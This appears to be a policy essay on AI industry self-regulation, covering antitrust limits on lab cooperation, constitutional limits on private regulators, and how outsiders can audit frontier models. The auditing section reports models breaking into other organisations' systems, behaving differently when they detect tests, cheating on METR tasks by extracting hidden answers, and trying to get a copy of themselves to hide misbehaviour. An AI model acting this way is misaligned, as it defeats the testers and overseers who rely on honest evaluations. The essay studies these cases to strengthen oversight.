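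Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere sells an alternative to the American labs. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), he warns governments and businesses against depending on foreign AI companies. His interest is a reason to examine his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he told an investment conference in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

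The charge is strongest against an agreed slowdown. A traditional cartel limits output or raises prices. If four labs each plan to spend $10 billion a year on training and agree to cut it by a fifth, each saves $2 billion without fearing that a rival will overtake it. Their customers wait longer for better models. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes an antitrust suit in which subscribers allege this harm. The slowdown could still benefit the public if it prevented a serious accident, but the labs would save the money either way.

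A shared test is much less like a cartel, especially if anybody can run it and each lab still decides when to train and release its models. Sharing a warning about an attack is even less like one. SAFA could answer part of Gomez's criticism by publishing its entry criteria and giving smaller companies and the public a real vote on standards. Its answer would be weaker if its founders alone decided which companies count as frontier developers.

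Some critics think concentration is the greater danger. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argues that several competing closed developers are much less risky than one, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further by helping defenders secure their own systems. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

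Whether a market of few companies is safer depends heavily on whether one developer could cause a catastrophe alone. If each developer has an independent 1% chance a year of doing so, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% with five developers and about 18% with 20. If other developers' models can usually contain the damage, 20 developers may be safer than five.

### Why a members' body enforces too little

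Companies can abuse self-regulation even when many of them compete, because they can gain market power by controlling how strictly their own body enforces its rules. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows this with a model of brokers who might cheat their customers. The brokers' body first decides how often to investigate and how to punish fraud, and the brokers then compete for customers under that policy. Because the body acts in its members' interest, it investigates less often than customers would choose.

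In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a broker manages a customer's money and could secretly keep $100 of the profit. An investigation always discovers the theft, and the broker loses both the $100 and the broker's fee. Each investigation costs $50, which the customer pays on top of the fee.

If the body investigates half of all brokers, the fee must be at least $100 to keep a broker honest. At that fee, a broker who steals has a 50% chance of keeping $200 and otherwise gets nothing, so on average he earns no more than an honest one. The customer pays the $100 fee plus an average of $25 for investigations, or $125. If the body investigates 80% of brokers, a fee of $25 is enough, because a broker who steals has a 20% chance of keeping $125. The customer then pays the $25 fee plus an average of $40 for investigations, or $65.

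Customers prefer the second policy and brokers prefer the first. Ordinary competition can't solve the problem, because customers should refuse a broker who offers to work for $60 under the first policy and could make $80 on average by stealing. Weak enforcement therefore keeps fees high even though the brokers never agree on a price. But there is a limit to how weak the body can make enforcement. If the service is worth $125 to customers, they will leave once the total cost exceeds that, so the body has to investigate at least half.

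DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that can also investigate brokers. Suppose each of its investigations costs $80, because it knows less about the business, and it threatens to take over and investigate 80% of brokers if that would be better for customers. Customers would then pay $25 in fees and $64 for investigations, or $89 in total. The brokers' body can keep the government out by investigating about 64% of brokers, which brings the customer's total cost to just over $88. About $56 of that is the brokers' fee, more than twice the $25 they would earn if the government took over.

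In the model, the self-regulatory body does just enough to keep the government from stepping in. The threat of intervention saves each customer about $37, even if the government never has to investigate anybody. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the theory in an experiment. The results matched the theory's predictions that self-regulation can give members market power and that government oversight can largely offset that power, even when the government is less efficient. The experiment used carefully chosen conditions, so it supports the model's logic but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real industry.

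A members' body can also weaken other kinds of punishment. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) compares investigations with reputational penalties. Investigations cost money but punish only people found guilty of fraud, while customers who leave after a bad result may punish an honest person who was unlucky. Members prefer investigations, but customers can be worse off if investigations replace the threat of leaving. For example, a bank might cancel its contract with Marlow as soon as one of Marlow's agents breaks into another company. If SAFA opened an inquiry, the bank might wait for the verdict, and Marlow would keep the business for months.

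In the 2005 model, brokers cheat their own customers, who can refuse to hire them. But many victims of an AI accident would never have bought anything from the lab. Medicare, for instance, couldn't have protected its files by choosing a stricter AI supplier, because the AI model that broke in belonged to a company testing it elsewhere. An AI industry body would therefore have even less reason than a brokers' body to satisfy the people its members might harm.

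This makes a credible government alternative more important, and its credibility depends on the government's ability to test models. In the example, if a government investigation cost $120 instead of $80, customers would pay $121 after a takeover. The brokers' body could then keep the government out by investigating only about 51% of brokers, barely more than it would choose with no threat. CAISI's budget is small. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the labs would have to create their standards body without relying on the US government to lead. A larger testing centre could make the labs' body stricter even if the centre never took over that body's work.

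## What United States competition and constitutional law allow

Rival labs can write a safety standard together without permission, but American law limits what they can do with it. Antitrust (competition) law restricts agreements between rivals, and it would apply in full to a body that the labs run without the government, as SAFA's founders plan. Congress could ease that restriction by giving an industry body official power under an agency's supervision, but the Constitution limits how much government power private parties can hold.

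### Which joint acts are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. They skip that test for price-fixing, limits on output and a few other practices, which are illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share warnings about ways around a model's safeguards, and these warnings carry little antitrust risk. A lab that receives one can repair its model and keep selling it, so the warning does not restrain any lab. Publishing safety research carries little risk for the same reason, and so does writing an open technical standard that any lab can use or ignore. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also treats incident reports and defensive techniques as safer to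 share. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of innovation are riskier subjects because labs compete on them.

Antitrust officials monitor even the safer kind of cooperation. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wouldn't discuss the case but said his staff monitored the issue, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

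An agreement to delay releases carries much more legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could treat it as a limit on output and therefore as illegal per se. The risk depends on how the pause is designed. If Marlow, the imaginary lab, pauses by itself after a bad test result, it has made no agreement. If Marlow and its rivals each sign a contract with the same auditor, who can order any of them to pause, they have a better defence, though one lab's failed test could still hold back another lab's model. The risk is greatest if the labs promise one another to stop. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also prove that the labs had an agreement.

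A safety motive may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that follows a failed test, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from a lab. But few companies would want to spend years defending a lawsuit to test this.

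Labs also take a serious risk if they use a standard to shut out a rival. In the 1950s the American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a heater made by Radiant Burners, and gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for it. Radiant claimed that its competitors had influenced the tests. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott. Frontier labs need computing power, so if SAFA's members agreed not to rent chips to any lab without SAFA's certificate, an excluded lab would have a similar case. Google could still set conditions for its own cloud customers, as long as it decided on them alone.

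### Boilers and plastic tubing

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that most American states have made law. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a short delay before it cut off the fuel. A McDonnell & Miller vice president sat on the ASME subcommittee for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply implying that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

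In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court reasoned that the two men had used the authority ASME gave them, and that ASME was in the best position to prevent the abuse. A jury had put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million, an amount that antitrust law normally triples.

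SAFA could get into the same trouble if a volunteer from one lab interpreted a standard in a way that ruled out a competitor's safeguard. It could reduce the risk by having its own staff write interpretations, publishing them, and letting the competitor appeal to people who work for neither company.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires sued a competitor instead of the standards body. Indian Head wanted the National Fire Protection Association to permit plastic tubing in its model electrical code, which many states adopt. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its 1980 meeting, where the proposal failed by four votes. The companies had not broken the association's rules, but a jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before the tripling that antitrust law requires.

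Allied Tube argued that it was lobbying, since states would turn the code into law. Antitrust law generally allows companies to ask a legislature for a law that hurts their competitors, but the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to packing a private meeting. The labs are therefore freer to lobby Congress for a rule that burdens open-weight developers than to push the same rule through SAFA's committees.

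### Protections that government can give

Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge their standards work, including testing against a standard, under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its activities also avoids triple damages for those activities.

This protection has large gaps. The Act does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body. Suppose engineers from Marlow rig a SAFA test and a rival loses $200 million as a result. If SAFA had filed a notice, it would owe no more than the $200 million and legal costs, but Marlow could owe triple the loss, or $600 million. The Act also covers only bodies with the five attributes in the White House's standards policy, such as openness and balance, so a body that three developers controlled might not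 qualify. It doesn't cover exchanges of unnecessary information about prices or sales, or agreements to divide up customers.

An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers companies themselves similar protection for joint research and testing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection partial. The law's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products, so it could cover four labs building a test together but not an agreement among them to delay their releases.

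Labs that want more certainty about a particular plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department said it did not intend to challenge a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to share information about cyberattacks. Reviews can be quick: early in the pandemic in 2020, the department promised answers on urgent health projects within seven days. But a letter covers only the plan that the companies described, and the department can later change its mind. State attorneys general and customers can sue even if the department does not.

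A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggests, would also protect labs from private lawsuits. The president or an official with delegated power must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Federal officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Companies have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, but only for actions the agreement covers. The government used this power in 2020 so that competing companies could coordinate supplies of masks and medicines. An agreement to test whether AI models can help with weapons would probably fit the Act more easily than an agreement to build fewer models, because Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase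 production.

Only Congress could create a new antitrust exemption, and it could make one narrow. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, let companies exchange technical details of cyberattacks without antitrust liability but did not excuse price-fixing or boycotts. A similar law for AI could exempt discussion of listed subjects, such as dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, but not release dates.

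If lawmakers want labs to stop at a particular level of danger, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is to require it by statute, so that a lab that stopped would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for a supervised body into the statute, as Thomas recommends, because agency supervision alone doesn't reliably protect such a body from antitrust suits. In 1963, the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer bring an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to him without giving him a hearing. The SEC supervised the exchange, but nothing in securities law required the exchange to treat him that way.

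### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on 12 September that labs must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, which needs no agreement between rivals. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. According to Holland & Knight, these might include capability checkpoints or limits on computing power. He wrote in a footnote that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

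FTC chairman Ferguson responded three days later at an event in Washington. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the labs wanted government to protect them from new competitors. According to The Indian Express, he was giving his personal opinion, not an FTC decision. His criticism fits a broad exemption much better than a narrow one. A waiver that let labs discuss attacks on their models would do little to keep out a new company, especially if it could join the discussion.

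OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported federal safety requirements but wrote on X that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane, compared the labs' talks to the airline industry's cooperation on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than these statements suggest, because OpenAI was talking about starting safety work, much of which is already legal, while Amodei's request also covered the coordinated limits that carry the greatest legal risk.

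Former officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said existing laws cover defective products. Scepticism about an exemption therefore comes from both parties, and some members of Congress share it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

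The Justice Department was more open to issuing guidance. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust work, said the administration was considering whether to update its advice on cybersecurity cooperation to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, Law360 reported, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than a waiver for conversations.

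The existing advice dates from 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. It helps a lab that wants to warn its rivals about an attack but doesn't settle whether labs can agree on the pace of development. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In February 2026, they opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. As of 4 December, they do not appear to have published a replacement or guidance on AI safety.

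The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts, who are unnamed, opposed a formal exemption, and several favoured guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have often passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another worried that agencies would start trading off competition against whatever social goals were popular at the time.

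On 18 September, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies deciding to do so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint relies heavily on the executives' public support for Amodei's essay. That may not be enough to prove an agreement, because an executive can praise a proposal without promising to delay a model. But if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand the companies' private messages.

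The Accord doesn't protect its signatories from such lawsuits either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, ruling that informal approval from federal officials gave them no immunity. The president's signature on a voluntary pact is more public than that approval was, but it isn't an exemption enacted by Congress. The six companies should probably keep release dates off the agenda when they meet to set minimum standards.

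### When a private body holds government power

A supervised self-regulatory organisation could avoid much of this antitrust risk, but courts would examine its power over unwilling companies. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give government power to private parties unless a government official stays in control.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half its miners, set working hours for the whole industry. A small mine would have had to follow rules written by its larger competitors. The Supreme Court struck the law down, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

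Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission and the commission set the prices. An AI industry body could therefore draft a rule requiring labs to test for six weeks, provided that a government official decided whether it became binding.

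Lawsuits over horse racing have tested how much control a government agency must have over a private body that writes rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the FTC's supervision. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to change the authority's rules, and two other appeals courts then upheld the scheme.

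The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement in 2024 but objected to the horse-racing authority's enforcement powers, because the authority could investigate, demand documents and seek penalties while the FTC mostly reviewed cases at the end. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' conflicting decisions and told them to reconsider. It does not appear to have ruled on the authority itself since then.

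The lower courts had to take account of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few days earlier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecom companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and critics complained that the FCC simply accepted its figures. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three because the company only advised and the FCC made the decision. The ruling is encouraging for Thomas's levy on computing power, since the industry body would propose a budget and the supervisor would approve it. A statutory cap on the levy would further reduce the legal risk.

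The doctrine also affects deemed status. An agency can adopt an edition of a private standard after reading it. But if a law made every future edition binding automatically, the private body could change the law by itself. This is awkward for AI because Hassabis wants to revise tests about every quarter, and an official would have to approve each revision.

Private bodies must also be fair to the companies they regulate. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had violated due process by letting Amtrak, the passenger railway, help regulate freight railways that compete with it for track. In the earlier dispute over Marlow's biology model, industry governors from rival labs could vote on Marlow's appeal. The Amtrak ruling is a strong legal reason to exclude them from that vote.

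### Alpine Securities and the timing of review

In 2023 FINRA tried to use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities for allegedly violating an earlier order. Alpine could appeal to the SEC, but the expulsion would take effect first and would probably put the firm out of business. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court let FINRA continue its hearing and did not find FINRA unconstitutional.

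An AI body that suspended a lab's main product could cause similar damage before any official had looked at the case. Thomas's July design avoids this by leaving suspensions to the supervisor. But his industry body would still decide whether a new model passed its tests, and a failed test can keep a product off the market as effectively as a suspension. If the supervisor ruled within ten days, Marlow would lose about $14 million, instead of the $200 million it lost during the 20-week appeal in the earlier example. Writers at the Cato Institute suggest setting fixed deadlines for agency review and deciding in advance whether a lab can release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

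They also point out that more government control makes a private regulator easier to defend in court but adds the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. In 1975, for example, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over securities exchanges and brokers' associations. The Cato writers would let private bodies handle research, testing and audits, but leave federal agencies to decide whether to punish a lab or block a model.

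### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, thinks closer supervision wouldn't be enough. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) bases this view on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires people who exercise significant executive power to be appointed as officers of the United States. The president appoints officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint less senior ones. FINRA's staff examine brokers and enforce federal law without being appointed in this way, so Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. The foundation made the same argument about FINRA in July, in a brief supporting the challenger in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

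Thomas addressed the nondelegation problem a week before Morgan's article. He would require the supervisor to approve every rule, and he notes that some courts also want it to be able to edit them. The supervisor could also enforce the rules, because giving the industry body sole enforcement power would raise the same problem. This answers *Carter Coal* well and fits what Congress did for horse racing. It doesn't fully answer Morgan, whose objection is about who holds the power, no matter how closely the supervisor watches them.

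Morgan's position would require a large change in the law. Courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body and have upheld SEC-supervised self-regulation for decades. But the argument has some judicial support, since one of the three judges in the Alpine case would have stopped FINRA's whole proceeding. A new AI body would also be easier to challenge successfully than FINRA, because striking down FINRA would disrupt a market that has relied on this kind of self-regulation since the 1930s.

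Congress could protect the body by having the government appoint its board. It did this for the board that oversees company auditors, which is legally a private non-profit with members appointed by the SEC. In 2010 the Supreme Court let that board continue but removed its members' extra protection against dismissal. The same change would damage Thomas's design, which relies on a board that the president can't remove. Letting only an agency impose fines and suspensions would probably be safer. The industry body would lose some authority but could still write drafts, test models and recommend penalties.

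| Form of body | Main legal risk | What would remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs that agree among themselves to slow down | An illegal limit on output | A statutory duty to slow down, a new exemption or possibly a Defense Production Act agreement |
| Voluntary standards body, such as SAFA | Members use a standard to shut out rivals | Open membership and independent decisions; a notice under the 2004 Act limits the body's damages |
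| Private verifiers licensed by government | A private verdict binds a developer | An agency that makes the final decision |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Private people hold government power | A supervisor that can change rules and reviews severe penalties first; government appointments, if courts accept Morgan's argument |

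## Can outsiders check systems they cannot see into?

American courts want a government official to have the last word over a private rule-writing body. The official also needs some way to tell when the body is wrong, which is difficult with frontier AI. Companies don't disclose everything they know about their models, and even the people who trained the models don't fully understand them.

### Secrecy and ignorance

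Suppose Marlow, the imaginary lab, measures its new model's skill at biology five times during training, and the score jumps between the third and fourth measurements. Marlow's engineers know which training data they added in between, but an outside tester who receives only the finished model doesn't know that the score jumped. The tester has good reason to ask the engineers for help, since they know where to look, but also good reason not to rely on their word, since they could leave out the jump and nobody outside would notice.

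Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some facts about its safety work would help malicious actors and others, such as details of training, are commercially sensitive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that, as in accounting, an auditor should see the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the argument holds whoever does the auditing.

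Marlow's own ignorance about its model is harder to fix, because it can't work out everything the model will do from the billions of numbers that make it up. It has to run tests and interpret the results. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this interpretation assumes the testers have thought of all the important threats, chosen tasks that resemble the real danger, and drawn out the model's full ability. The paper argues that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, and that regulation should require developers to state and defend them.

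This ignorance weakens every position on who should write the rules. Labs that police themselves, public testers and licensed verifiers all can't be sure a model is safe. An industry body may set a limit of 50 on a biology test without knowing whether a score of 50 is dangerous. An agency that can block models could block a harmless one or let a dangerous one through. A court can order Marlow to hand over its training records, but it can't get an explanation that Marlow doesn't have. The case for deferring to industry is also weaker, because Marlow's engineers know far more than outsiders about how they built the model but only somewhat more about what it will do.

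### What each level of access can reveal

Researchers usually describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and often lets the tester retrain the model on their own data. White-box access lets the tester examine everything inside the model. An auditor may also need access to records and people, so the table divides access a little differently.

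| What the auditor can reach | What it can reveal | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Dangerous help that ordinary users can get | Abilities behind the filters; models that only staff use |
| The model's internals | What the model can do without its safeguards; signs that it is holding back | How it came to behave that way |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded cheating, and when a problem appeared | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
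| Staff and internal deployments | Gaps between written policy and practice; warnings that managers overruled | Whatever the company hides, if it chooses whom the auditor meets |

The public interface is poorly suited to testing the limits of what a model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and that caps on the number of requests may prevent testers from collecting enough results.

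Several models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 during training or testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught such incidents. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wants outsiders to examine the whole training run. They would look at intermediate versions of the model, the tasks it practised on, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a model stopped cheating halfway through training, these records might help show whether it had learned to be honest or to avoid detection.

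Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor takes on trust. A *limited* audit lasts a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but largely relies on the company's statements. A *moderate* audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and interviews its staff, which can expose negligence and selective reporting but probably not fraud. A *high* audit runs for years with access to everything and should catch most concealment. A *very high* audit would use several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections to catch a company actively trying to deceive them.

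In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered high assurance very difficult and very high assurance infeasible. They recommended a limited audit for every frontier system and, soon, a moderate one for the most advanced developers.

The difference matters if Marlow has secretly trained a second model. A limited or moderate audit would probably miss it, but a high audit could find it by checking how Marlow used its computing power. Suppose Marlow has 100,000 chips, which could run for 216 million hours in a 90-day quarter, and its records account for only 146 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the missing 70 million hours are enough for a training run of about 10²⁶ operations. The chips may have been idle, but the auditor would know to ask about those hours. The auditor would also need a count of the chips from somebody other than Marlow.

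An audit can also be right about what it covers and still mislead. Marlow's chatbot might pass every test while the auditors never examine an agent that only Marlow's staff use and that has passwords to the company's servers. Or Marlow might give the chatbot access to the web a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company and to state when a conclusion stops being valid.

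After an accident, a regulator may know less about what happened than the lab's customers do. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an outside investigator typically starts with only the model's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. A business that uses another company's model has logs of the instructions it gave and the actions its agents took. If one of Marlow's agents damaged a hospital's files and Marlow refused to cooperate, the regulator could still learn a good deal from the hospital's logs, but it would not have the training records.

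Technical tools can't fully replace cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already run commercially, but the review found them ready only if whoever runs the model cooperates and its users have no more than moderate skill.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor gives Marlow's agent 300 independent chances to break a safety rule, and it never does. If the agent broke the rule 1% of the time, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* tests with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

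A 1% limit is not very reassuring for a popular product. If customers gave the agent 2 million tasks a day, it could break the rule almost 20,000 times and still be under the limit. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, the 300 results might provide little more evidence than 30 would, and 30 tests without a failure would only support a limit of about 10%.

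The calculation also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 tests and always keeps the rule in those, but breaks it 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. Only the other 30 tests are then informative, and the chance that the agent passes all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. About one auditor in five would certify a failure rate below 1% for an agent that fails 5% of the time in use. If the agent recognised every test, every auditor would make this mistake, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

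Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected when they were undergoing an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. Its engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but a language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it.

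There is evidence that current models can do this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions joint research by Apollo and OpenAI that found models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reason about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These findings don't show how often a model fools its testers, which an auditor would need to know to correct the calculation.

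METR's evaluation also showed how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
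|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. A law restricting models with a horizon above 40 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the scoring rules and exempted it under the third. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

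METR also found some reassurance in the misbehaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and hiding things, which suggested that it would catch worse behaviour too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This caution is sensible, but it means that either result can be cause for concern. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle the question, because that requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

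### What happened when Boeing checked its own planes

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing had its own unit for this, with around 1,500 employees overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. The employees represented the FAA when they approved a design, but Boeing selected them, paid them and decided on their promotions.

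Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

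A congressional inquiry by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had known of the danger for years. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The inquiry also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

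A Boeing pilot found this problem six years before the first crash, but the company kept it from the FAA. The case supports using insiders, because they knew where the danger was, but it also shows why a regulator can't depend on insiders whose careers the company controls. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the case that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest and that people who report safety problems need independence and protection from retaliation.

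Congress changed the system in December 2020 but still let manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA, because the agency had too few engineers. The new law requires the FAA to approve each of these employees and forbids managers to interfere with their certification work. It also makes manufacturers disclose details of safety-critical systems and protects their staff from retaliation for reporting violations. The FAA had already taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it did not let Boeing resume issuing some of them until September 2025. In 2024, an expert panel created under the law reported that Boeing's certification unit, though reorganised, still left room for retaliation against its employees.

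The FAA could at least demand documents from Boeing and ground its planes. Voluntary testers of frontier AI can do neither, so any remedy for secrecy requires either the lab's permission or a new law.

### Lent engineers and secret tests

Companies can lend engineers to an outside testing body without any law. Nguyen and colleagues want the labs to do this so that the body can build shared testing tools. Each lab gains from good tools, and other people can inspect the software the engineers write. But if Marlow's engineer judged Marlow's own model and then returned to Marlow, the arrangement would repeat the FAA's mistake. Lent staff should therefore build the tools, leave judging the models to others, and not see any questions the body wants to keep from their employer.

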